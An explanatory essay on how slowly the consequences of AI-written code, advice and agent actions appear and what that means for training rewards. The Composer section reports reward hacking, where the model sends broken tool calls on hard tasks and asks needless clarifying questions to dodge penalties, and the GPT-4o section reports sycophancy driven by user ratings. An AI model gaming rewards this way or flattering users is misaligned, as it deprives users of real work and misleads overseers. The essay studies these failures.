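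Some defects take longer to find than others, so labels assigned at day 90 can favor the worse habit. Suppose 10% of the fixes that report errors are defective, and the company finds all of those defects within 90 days. Of the fixes that discard errors, 20% are defective, but the company finds only a fifth of those defects in time. The company would then label 90% of the first kind clean and 96% of the second. Training on these labels would push the assistant towards fixes that discard errors, which are defective twice as often. If every kind of defect were equally likely to be found by day 90, the wrong labels would make good and bad habits look more alike, but the better habit would still score higher on average.

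Labelling defects as soon as they appear also means that every label a new version of the assistant receives in its first 90 days marks a defect, because no change can count as clean until the 90-day wait is over. A company that trained on labels as they arrived could easily conclude that each new version was worse than the last.

When a label is corrected later, a defect predictor can simply train on the example again, but the policy is harder to correct because by then it has had 90 days of updates built on the wrong reward.

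### Bug fixes to AI-written code

The ten projects in the table predate coding agents, so their delays are for code written by humans. For agents, the best evidence on defects comes from Xia and Miller, who tracked every line added to their 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line that disappeared or changed, they identified the commit responsible and classified that commit's purpose.

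Overall, lines of code written by agents changed at about the same rate as lines written by humans in the same repository. The estimated rate was 11% higher for agents' lines, with a confidence interval from 15% lower to 45% higher. But bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than human lines (interval 6% to 116%). Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines.

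In these data, counting bug fixes after one month would have shown a difference in the same direction as counting them after six, which is encouraging for anyone choosing an early signal. Agents' and human code both received fixes fastest in the first few weeks, and the gap between them opened early and then stayed fairly steady. Survival would not have revealed the problem, because agents' lines survived at least as often as human ones in the raw figures.

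Rahman and colleagues describe another study with a similar result. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked at pull requests in 218 repositories and checked whether a later pull request fixed a problem in the same file within 30 days. The odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones.

Other results are less clear. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' code and 32.5% of those that modified human code, a difference too small to be significant. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result for bug fixes depended on how they classified the commits. Keyword rules agreed with human labels much less often than language models did. In an earlier test, a rule that used "auth" to identify security work also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits.

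Some of the "human" code in all these studies probably came from AI, since developers can paste in a model's output without recording it. That would make the real difference larger than the measured one. On balance, agents' code in this period probably needed more fixing than human code, but the absolute difference was modest, at 13 extra lines per 1,000 over six months.

### Vulnerabilities

Security holes take much longer to appear than ordinary defects. A broken payment page annoys customers straight away, but a vulnerability can do nothing noticeable until somebody goes looking for it. Tran and colleagues measured the time between the commit that introduced a vulnerability in Linux and the commit that fixed it:

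| Time from introduction to fix | Share of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Under a week | 0.25% |
| A week to a month | 2.51% |
| A month to a year | 29.20% |
| One to five years | 40.27% |
| Over five years | 27.77% |

The paper also cites earlier research by Alexopoulos and colleagues, which found a median of 1,363.5 days and a mean of 1,733 days for Linux. At Composer's pace, the median gives a delay ratio of about 6,500.

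A 90-day wait would be almost useless here. To get reliable labels, Tran and colleagues used only Linux commits from 2020 and 2021, whose vulnerabilities had had roughly five years to come to light. By their figures, more than a quarter of vulnerabilities would still be undiscovered after that long. No coding agent in wide use today has existed long enough for anyone to have labelled its work this way.

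Automatic scanners return results within minutes. Xia and Miller ran one, Semgrep, on the files in each commit before and after the change, and found that agents introduced high-severity warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per line of source code. But a scanner detects only the patterns in its rules and raises some false alarms, so its warnings are another proxy.

### The cost of later maintenance

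Maintenance accounts for a large share of software costs, around 70% in one classic analysis that Rahman and colleagues cite. Much of that cost is unrelated to defects. For example, code that works correctly can be so tangled that every later change takes longer.

He and colleagues looked for this effect in 806 open-source repositories that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file, and matched the adopters with 1,380 similar repositories that showed no sign of using Cursor. Then they compared how the two groups changed over time, a design called *difference-in-differences*. If the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, any extra change among the adopters is the effect of adopting Cursor.

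In the first month, adopters of the assistant added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. That gain had disappeared after two months, so a company that looked only at the first month's output would have overestimated the assistant's benefit. Warnings from static analysis (software that inspects code without running it) rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. A further statistical model linked the build-up of warnings and complexity to slower development later.

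The parallel-development assumption is hard to verify because a team may adopt Cursor just as it starts an ambitious new phase. Half of the adopting repositories had three or fewer contributors, and the models of 2024 and early 2025 were much weaker than current ones. So the exact percentages may not apply to a large company today.

Xia and Miller found a related pattern in later data. When the share of a repository's code written by agents was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher.

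Both results describe whole projects. If development slows in the autumn, nobody can say how much of the delay came from one edit in the spring, so the slowdown can't serve as a reward for individual edits. Complexity and static-analysis warnings are easier to use, because software can measure how much each edit adds to them on the day the assistant writes it.

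## How long the consequences of advice and agent actions take to appear

A company can look up who changed a line of code and when, even years later. The effects of advice are harder to trace, because the user acts on it elsewhere after the conversation ends, or doesn't act on it at all.

### Acting, seeing the result and recording it

The outcome delay for advice is the time it takes for the user to act, the result to show, and somebody to record it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot in January whether to leave a secure job for a start-up. She resigns in March, and by April of the next year she can tell that the move was a mistake. The first two steps take 15 months. The third may never happen, because she has no reason to return to the conversation and report the result.

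Developers can shorten only the third wait, and most don't try. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer a version of their chatbots optimised for users' long-term well-being. They point out that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did or helped with the original problem. Finding out requires follow-up, and the answers are hard to turn into frequent training signals.

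The best evidence therefore comes from trials in which researchers contacted people again. The researchers chose the follow-up date, which is a limitation for any delay ratio based on these trials. A follow-up after two weeks shows what had happened by then, but the advice may have its main effect much earlier or much later.

### Personal advice after two to three weeks

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. A representative sample of 2,302 UK residents talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies and interests. Everyone answered questions about mood and well-being before the conversation and straight after it, and about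 95% did so again two to three weeks later.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the control group, which had discussed hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice.

Immediately after the conversation, the advised group scored 0.09 points lower than the control group on a combined measure of well-being (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). At the follow-up two or three weeks later, the gap was 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who rewarded users' mood at the end of a conversation would have trained the model to steer people away from their problems, with no sign of a lasting benefit.

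A developer could predict early and very accurately who will act on advice, and may still know little about whether the advice helps. People who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report having done so. Those who followed it rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale, and their well-being had improved more. But all of this was equally true of people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues think that people who were already motivated to change something may have been both more likely to follow advice and more likely to feel better.

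In an exploratory analysis, people also followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them, but a broader measure of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed no such link. This evidence is weak, but it is a reason to worry about rewarding a model for being persuasive.

In one comparison in the trial, the early and late measures moved in the same direction. Participants randomly assigned to a version of the chatbot that had their personal details followed its advice slightly more often than those who got advice from a version without them (77.7% against 73.6%), and their well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 points higher. Even so, the personalised advice did no more for well-being than a chat about hobbies.

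The trial can't show whether advice is better than no conversation, since the control group also had a pleasant chat. It also covered only a single conversation, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies. Effects could build up when people return for advice every week. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which longer exposure to sycophantic advice affected people's satisfaction with their social lives.

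### Medical advice after eight and fourteen days

In a clinic, the first wait, between advice and action, is short because the clinician usually acts before the patient goes home. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o. It reads the clinician's notes during a visit and responds with a green tick, a yellow warning or a red alert in under three seconds on average.

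*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits over 11 weeks. About half the clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic, had an AI decision support tool. As an early measure, independent physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

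The late measure was a phone call eight days after the visit. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. The relative reduction of about 12% is close to the reduction in treatment errors, so the call results are consistent with the physicians' assessments but can't confirm the benefit. Only about 38.5% of patients answered, and Korom and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

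AI Consult's alerts predicted the physicians' grades fairly well. The physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the last treatment alert was red, 54.0% where it was yellow and 33.6% where it was green. But when Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models grade the visits with the same instructions, the models' grades showed reductions in treatment errors of 21.5% and 19.1%. A developer who relied on those grades would have thought the tool 50% to 70% more effective than the physicians' grades showed. OpenAI also made the model behind AI Consult, so the grading models may have been biased toward the kind of notes it encourages.

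A successor trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients for longer. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Experts again preferred the AI group's notes, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher in the AI group.

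Experts judged that treatment failed within 14 days, the main outcome, in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment seems reasonable, because the groups were unevenly spread between clinics (one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group). But when the direction of an effect depends on the adjustment, the raw outcome is unsuitable as a reward. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

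Several things could explain why better notes didn't lead to clearly healthier patients. Penda's care was already good by local standards. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, clinicians had fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues also say that 14 days may have been too short to show a difference. Missing a patient's high blood pressure, for example, may do no visible harm for years.

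Rare outcomes cause a further delay. Deaths and hospital admissions matter most, but they affected only 0.4% of patients in the control group and 0.3% in the AI group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients in each group. For 0.4% and 0.3% this comes to about 55,000, or 110,000 in total, before any allowance for patients of the same clinician having similar results. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations that also put the number above 100,000. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so a trial that enrolled every visitor would need 100 days to reach that size. Each patient's outcome takes two weeks to observe, but learning whether the tool prevents deaths and admissions would take nearly four months.

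### Learning after the help has gone

A tutor's work can be judged later by what students can do without the tutor. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) measured this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had only notes and textbooks. On the practice problems, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. All the students then took an exam without help. The GPT Base group did 17% worse than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group did about the same as the control group.

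The exam in this trial came soon after the practice, though people often cite the trial as an example of short-term gains and long-term harm. The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that each study session began with practice and ended with the exam. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* gives the length of a session as 90 minutes. The scores diverged because the students lost the AI's help. A developer could therefore run the same kind of test on the day of the lesson and avoid rewarding a tutor for doing the homework.

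*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) did include a delayed test. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI, then took unaided tests immediately afterward and a week later. Students with AI scored higher on the first test, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for those who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. A same-day unaided test would have revealed the problem in the Turkish school, but in this study it would have overstated the lasting benefit of having AI write the essay.

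These two trials had conflicting results on whether an ordinary chatbot harms learning, but their tasks differed enough that both could be right. Neither covers a whole school year. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers eleven quarters of activity on a commercial learning platform after the release of ChatGPT, and reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained. It compares problems and settings where AI was easier or harder to use, without random assignment, so it is weaker evidence about causes.

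The randomised trials of advice and tutoring have short follow-up periods. Even *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being chatbot for students, lasted only six weeks, and most people would not change jobs or finish a course in that time.

### Purchases and changes to online services

When an agent sends offers, sets prices or rearranges a shop's web page, customers may take time to respond. The closest measurements come from online businesses, which have long studied the same kinds of action taken by their own staff or simpler software.

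Advertising is the simplest case. Someone who clicks on an advertisement today may buy the product immediately, next week or never. Until the purchase happens, the advertiser can't tell a slow customer from someone who will never buy. Advertisers therefore have to choose how long after a click to keep counting purchases, and they face the same trade-off as a company deciding how long to wait before it presumes a code change is clean.

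How often people buy also varies a great deal by product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of travel, where bookings are so infrequent that a service needs other signs that a customer intends to buy. Airbnb's pricing experiments typically last four months.

Sigerson and colleagues base their paper on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. In the typical problem they consider, a company tests a change to its ranking algorithm, which decides what users see first. The company has a week of clicks, comments and return visits from a randomised experiment, and wants to know how the change will affect the number of daily users six months later. They suggest that chatbot developers may have a similar problem when they adjust a model or its instructions.

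On social media, the participants said, the effect of a ranking change on daily users has a half-life of around one month. This means that after a month the effect has reached half of its eventual size. If it follows a simple exponential curve, the effect after *t* days is

*E*(*t*) = *E*_final × (1 − 2^(−*t*/30))

Under the assumed curve, an experiment shows only 15% of the final effect after one week, 28% after two weeks and 87.5% after 90 days. Most online experiments last two weeks or less, according to a survey of 13 organisations that Sigerson and colleagues cite. Google has reported that a similar curve fits its experiments on the number of advertisements.

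If every change had the same half-life, the company could multiply each one-week result by 6.7 (which would also multiply the noise), and the best change would still come first. When half-lives differ, one-week results can put changes in the wrong order. Suppose one change eventually raises daily users by 1% with a half-life of three days, and another raises them by 2% with a half-life of 30 days. After a week, the first shows a gain of 0.8% and the second only 0.3%, so a model trained on one-week results would learn to prefer the change with half the eventual benefit.

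Effects can also take longer than this to appear. Pandora, a music streaming service, varied how many advertisements listeners heard in a 21-month experiment. Sigerson and colleagues report that effects after one year could be more than double those at two months. On the same exponential curve, a doubling between those dates implies a half-life of about two months, so Pandora would have needed about four months to see three quarters of the final effect. The delay makes sense if listeners tolerate extra advertisements for a while and gradually stop listening.

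Other effects shrink over time. When Pinterest, an image-sharing service, tested notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. A developer therefore can't assume that an early effect will grow.

These figures describe changes that stay in place, so applying them to agents takes some care. A Pandora listener in the twelfth month had heard a year of extra advertisements, so the effect came from hundreds of small exposures. The effect of one badly judged email from an agent may be over within days. But if the agent writes to the same customers every week, or is short on one delivery after another like the buyer in the simulated wholesale business, the effects of its actions add up as Pandora's did. No single action then accounts for the result, so the developer would have to judge the agent's general behavior over months.

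### Delay ratios for the three kinds of work

Composer's loop of about five hours gives a common yardstick:

- 30 days: 30 × 24 / 5 = 144
- 90 days: 90 × 24 / 5 = 432
- one year: 365 × 24 / 5 = 1,752

| Kind of work | Earliest signal | Outcome of interest | Typical delay | Delay ratio | Source | How solid the delay is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: ordinary defects | Test results, in minutes | Someone finds a defect and traces it to the change | About 90 days | 432 | Cabral and colleagues | Measured in ten open-source projects, with medians from 15 to 416.5 days; human-written code only |
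| Code: vulnerabilities in Linux | Scanner warnings, in minutes | Developers fix the vulnerability | Median 1,363.5 days | About 6,500 | Alexopoulos and colleagues, cited by Tran and colleagues | Measured, but for one project and only for vulnerabilities that somebody found |
| Advice: personal problems | Mood and intention to act, straight after the conversation | Well-being | 2 to 3 weeks | 67 to 101 | Luettgau and colleagues | Follow-up date that the researchers chose |
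| Advice: primary care | Alerts, in seconds | Treatment failure | 14 days | 67 | Agweyu and colleagues | Follow-up period that the researchers chose, and possibly too short |
| Advice: tutoring | Unaided test on the same day | Unaided test later | 7 days | 34 | Contractor and Reyes | Test date that the researchers chose |
| Advice: careers and money | User's rating, in minutes | Career or finances years later | No measurement | No measurement | None | None |
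| Agent actions: advertising a product | Click, in seconds | Purchase | Varies by product; 30 days as an example | 144 | None | Illustrative counting period, not a measured delay |
| Agent actions: ranking content | Clicks, in seconds | Number of daily users | About 30 days to half the final effect | 144 | Sigerson and colleagues | Experts' estimate for social media |
| Agent actions: number of advertisements | Early response, in days | Effect after a year of exposure | One year | 1,752 | Pandora's experiment, reported by Sigerson and colleagues | Long experiment on one service; the one-year point is a choice |
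| Agent actions: running a company's operations | Task completed, in minutes or hours | Effect on the business | No measurement | No measurement | None | None |

The low ratios for advice are the least reliable numbers in the table. They are based on when researchers stopped following up, and short trials are easier to fund. The effects of a career decision or a missed diagnosis could easily take as long to appear as those of code.

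Some outcomes never become observable. The woman who joined the start-up can't find out how she would have done in her old job. A trial could compare many people who received different advice, but it would show only the average difference between the groups, so a reward for her conversation would still have to be based on a guess. If an agent turns down a supplier, nobody learns whether that supplier would have delivered on time. And if an agent leaves a customer database open to the internet and an intruder copies it without leaving a trace, the company may record the job as a success and never correct the record.

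## Choosing an early signal and seeing where it fails

A developer who can't wait for the outcome can use many earlier signals. For a coding assistant, these include whether an edit passes its tests, whether the user accepts it, and whether it is still in the code that evening. For a chatbot, they include users' ratings and complaints, and whether users come back. For an agent on a long job, the developer can track the smaller goals it completes along the way.

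These signals differ in how soon they arrive, how noisy they are, whether they lie on the causal path to the outcome, and how easily a model can raise them without improving the outcome.

### Comparing the signals

Speed is the easiest of these to judge. At Composer's pace, a signal has to arrive within about five hours for the data to be fresh, or perhaps within a few weeks if the developer uses the best methods for stale data.

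Noise matters less than one might expect. Suppose the company wants to know which of two habits causes fewer defects, and estimates the difference from *n* changes of each kind. The expected squared error of its estimate is roughly

*b*² + σ²/*n*

where *b* is the signal's consistent error and σ is its noise. Say that test results have *b* = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, while complaints have *b* = 0.01 and σ = 1. With 100 changes, the tests give the better estimate (0.0029 against 0.0101). At 400 the two are equal, and at 10,000 the squared error from the tests is about 12 times larger. Training runs use many rollouts, so a developer can often afford the noisier signal if it has less consistent error. Sigerson and colleagues make a similar point about experiments: larger ones can rely on proxies that are less sensitive but better aligned with the outcome.

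Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress with feedback from real users, even when the data are fresh. User surveys are hard to turn into a score for every item. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of 18 workshop participants, mostly from large online platforms. One platform's predictions of survey answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation.

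A signal lies on the causal path if the model's action affects the outcome through the signal. Downloads do in the book recommendation example, because a customer has to download a book before reading it. Passing tests don't lie on the path to fewer defects, because correct code causes both. A higher pass rate therefore comes with fewer defects only while training raises it by making the code more correct.

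A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described how acting on a correlation can break it. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that increased activity on day 7 also increased it on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity but might not change day-60 activity.

A click on a notification is also a poor measure of the notification's effect, because someone who opens an app every morning may click on a notification but would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes an Instagram system that chose notifications by their incremental impact (how much they changed what people did) instead of their predicted click rate. The system sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not decline.

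The effort needed to raise a signal matters because training strengthens whatever raises the score. Cunningham and colleagues' participants found that actions requiring more effort or intent, such as writing a longer comment or bookmarking a post, tended to matter more for keeping users. A misleading headline can easily get clicks but is less likely to get bookmarks.

This concern grows with the power of the learning system. Harry Shum, a vice president at Bing, wrote in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's post *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that once the system is powerful enough, the choice of surrogate measure strongly influences the results it returns.

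The table applies these criteria to the common signals. The entries are rough judgements, and a particular product could differ.

| Signal | Arrives within | Noise | Link to the late outcome | Cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code passes tests | Minutes to hours | Low | Correct code tends to pass, but tests cover only some faults | Write code that handles only the tested cases |
| User accepts an edit | Seconds to hours | Medium | A rejected edit can't cause defects, but users accept many faulty ones | Make the edit look tidy, or offer only easy edits |
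| Edit stays in place | Hours to months | High at first | People remove faults they have found | Hide the fault |
| User complains in a follow-up (fewer is better) | About an hour | High | Complaints reveal failures that the user noticed | Hide the failure, or agree with the user |
| User rates an answer | Seconds | High | Ratings measure how the answer seemed at the time | Flatter the user |
| User returns | Days to weeks | High | Useful help brings people back, but so do dependence and unsolved problems | Send reminders, or leave the job half done |
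| Agent completes a sub-goal | Minutes to hours | Low if software can check it | The step may be necessary without being sufficient | Satisfy the check and neglect its purpose |

Adding a measure of code complexity to the imaginary company's same-day signals wouldn't catch the edit that discards errors, and a model could game the measure. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to improve its complexity score.

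### Composer's rewards and two ways around them

In Cursor's live comparison of Composer versions, the new version had 2.28% more persistent edits, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and 10.3% faster responses. The faster responses could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error or say how long an edit had to stay in place to count as persistent. The results are decent evidence that real-time training can improve signals from real users, but they don't show whether the new version's edits had fewer defects.

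The same post describes two failures. In the first, Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, which Composer uses to do things like read a file or run a command. Composer then learned to send broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Some invented numbers show why. Let a success earn 1 and a failure −1. If the chance of success is *p*, an honest attempt earns on average

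*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

which is negative when *p* is below 50%. A discarded example earns nothing, so a broken call is better than an honest attempt on every task with worse than even odds. The model doesn't need a plan to cheat. Updates make failed attempts less likely and never make broken calls less likely, so broken calls gradually take over on hard tasks.

Cursor fixed the rule by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt is never worse, because its expected reward, 2*p* − 1, can't fall below −1.

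The other failure came from calculating part of the reward from Composer's edits. Because a bad edit could lose reward, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which contained no code to penalise.

Cursor's Tab model also receives no penalty for making no suggestion, but a missing suggestion barely inconveniences the programmer. Someone who asks Composer for a change and gets an unnecessary question still doesn't have the change, and Composer's reward didn't account for that.

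One possible fix is to penalize each question. If a good edit scores 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, the model does best by asking whenever its chance of a good edit is below 50%. A penalty of 0.5 per question lowers that threshold to 25%. A penalty of 1 lowers it to zero, so the model would have no reason to ask, however ambiguous the request.

In this simple version, the number of questions would stop rising once the model was asking on every task below the threshold. Cursor's problem was worse because the incentive never reversed, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to an unspecified quirk in their reward function. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. They caught the problem by monitoring that rate and changed the reward to stabilise it, but don't give the new formula.

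Both rules let the model avoid a penalty by not doing the task. A developer can look for this kind of fault before training by listing every way a rollout can end, including timeouts and discarded examples, and working out the reward for each.

### Cheating that users don't notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people provide the feedback. A model that cheats in a simulator simply gets a higher score, but users who are trying to get work done are "less forgiving", so each attempt to game the reward is in effect a bug report.

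This seems right for failures that users notice. An unnecessary question immediately annoys the person who has to answer it. But the edit that discards errors looks like a success in the hour before Composer gets its feedback. By the time somebody notices the missing payments in the fourth month, a model on Composer's schedule will have had nearly 600 updates.

Training can correct a failure that users notice only if the failure also affects the reward. Broken tool calls presumably annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance couldn't count against the behaviour. The two failures in the post are ones that Cursor found, so they tell us little about how many slower-to-appear failures it missed.

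As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, the argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, so that a higher reward means a better model. The reward may not capture this for faults that take months to appear. A simulator can have an advantage with these faults, because a developer can make a payment fail on purpose and check whether the software reports it. Few users would do that within an hour of accepting an edit.

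Jackson and colleagues expect clearer feedback on longer tasks because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Users should then notice more of the faults visible in that work, but they would still miss a security hole that nobody looks for until the next year.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with user ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

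OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a longer account published on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

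It is easy to see how this could happen when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one. Adding user ratings shifts the total by 0.125 in favour of flattery, and another change shifts it by 0.1. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.025, and training pushes towards it. (OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.)

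OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' positive signals, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test's measures included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, which are unlikely to reveal that a model has become too good at winning approval.

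It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It hasn't published a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. But the explanation is plausible. In the experiments that led to RLHS, a method of training on simulated hindsight, ratings rose while the real usefulness of the advice fell.

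The case is weaker evidence about late outcomes, because OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release and has not reported how the flattery affected anyone months later. A better early signal, such as how often the model endorses bad plans in a test, could have revealed the problem. OpenAI has since said it will include sycophancy evaluations in its release process and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

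It also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would help if people come to regret acting on flattering advice, but not if they stay satisfied because they never find out the advice was bad.

### Rewards that crowd out well-being

Anderson and colleagues argue that the conflict between approval and benefit is built into the way developers train chatbots. Their argument has four main steps:

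1. Developers train models on people's preferences between responses, usually within a single session, because these judgements are cheap to collect.
2. The effects that matter for well-being, such as regret or progress towards a goal, appear days or weeks later and are hard to observe.
3. Training therefore uses dense proxies such as engagement and perceived helpfulness, and the model gets better at those.
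4. Tests of single sessions use much the same signals, so they miss harms that build up over many conversations.

Early signals can provide far more data than late outcomes. If a chatbot gets a score for every reply, each conversation has ten replies, and one user in 100 answers a later follow-up, the developer collects 1,000 immediate scores for each follow-up answer.

One example is a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a romantic interest's mixed signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and might be true, so a rater who sees only that reply has no reason to mark it down. But if the chatbot gives the same kind of answer for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, and scores for individual replies won't reflect that delay.

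Anderson and colleagues suggest three replacements, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. The second is to train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out and use its predictions to reward the policy. The third is to compare whole conversations by their eventual results, for example by preferring those that led to less regret. Even the first requires research to check that the behaviour helps, so all three still depend on late outcomes.

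Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode with voluntary follow-ups, in which users can overrule the model. They do so because critics could object that follow-ups are noisy and intrusive, or that a chatbot trained to improve people's lives would be paternalistic. The design addresses much of the worry about paternalism but makes measurement harder. People who choose such a mode and answer questions weeks later probably differ from those who don't, so a model trained on their answers might suit other users badly.

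The steps about measurement are convincing. There is less evidence that training on late outcomes would produce a better adviser, because nobody has built the proposed mode and compared it with an ordinary chatbot. The UK trial of personal advice found no lasting benefit to well-being over a chat about hobbies, but it didn't find lasting harm either. Anderson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI. Anderson and colleagues' accounts of users developing delusions come from press reports, which can't show how common this is.

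Anderson and colleagues are too generous in accepting immediate preference as a reasonable objective for coding. Programmers can see at once whether an edit stops a crash, but not whether it will cause a defect in four months. Whether immediate preference is a reasonable objective depends on how much of the result users can judge at the time, and for a lot of code they can judge no more than they can for career advice.

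### When online platforms got the sign wrong

Online platforms have run some experiments long enough to observe a *sign reversal*, in which a change improves the early signal but worsens the late outcome, or vice versa. Sigerson and colleagues' participants consider reversals rare overall, but changes to content quality are one exception.

The most detailed example is an experiment on a search engine that Sigerson and colleagues identify as Bing. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, deliberately gave half of 2.2 million users worse results for 47 days. On the first day, those users made about 2.5% more distinct queries per session, and for the first three days they also started more sessions. The number of sessions then fell, and the cumulative difference took almost two weeks to become statistically significant.

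At first, people who got badly degraded search results rephrased their queries to find what they needed. Within weeks they were returning to the search engine less often, and more of their queries were simple, such as the name of a website they wanted to visit. Song and colleagues think these users had lost trust in the engine for harder questions.

Facebook and YouTube have reported reversals over longer periods:

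| Change | Early result | Later result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality terms, including those against clickbait, from some users' rankings | After one month, activity was up on most measures (impressions by about 0.4%) | After two years, activity was down | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was up | Sigerson and colleagues |
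| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and was up | Cunningham and colleagues |

These three results come from company accounts, leaked documents and a journalist's book, and they have no margins of error, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size. But the same pattern appears in Facebook's ranking test, where the company made quality worse, and in the other two cases, where quality was improved.

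In each case, lower quality seems to get more activity out of people who are already there while giving them less reason to return. The extra activity appears at once and the loss of users builds up slowly. Suppose a change raises activity per user by 0.4% immediately but drives away 0.1% of users every month. Total activity after *t* months, relative to no change, is

1.004 × 0.999^*t*

This ratio is above 1 for nearly four months, but after two years it is about 0.98, a loss of 2%. The change would have looked beneficial in a one-month experiment.

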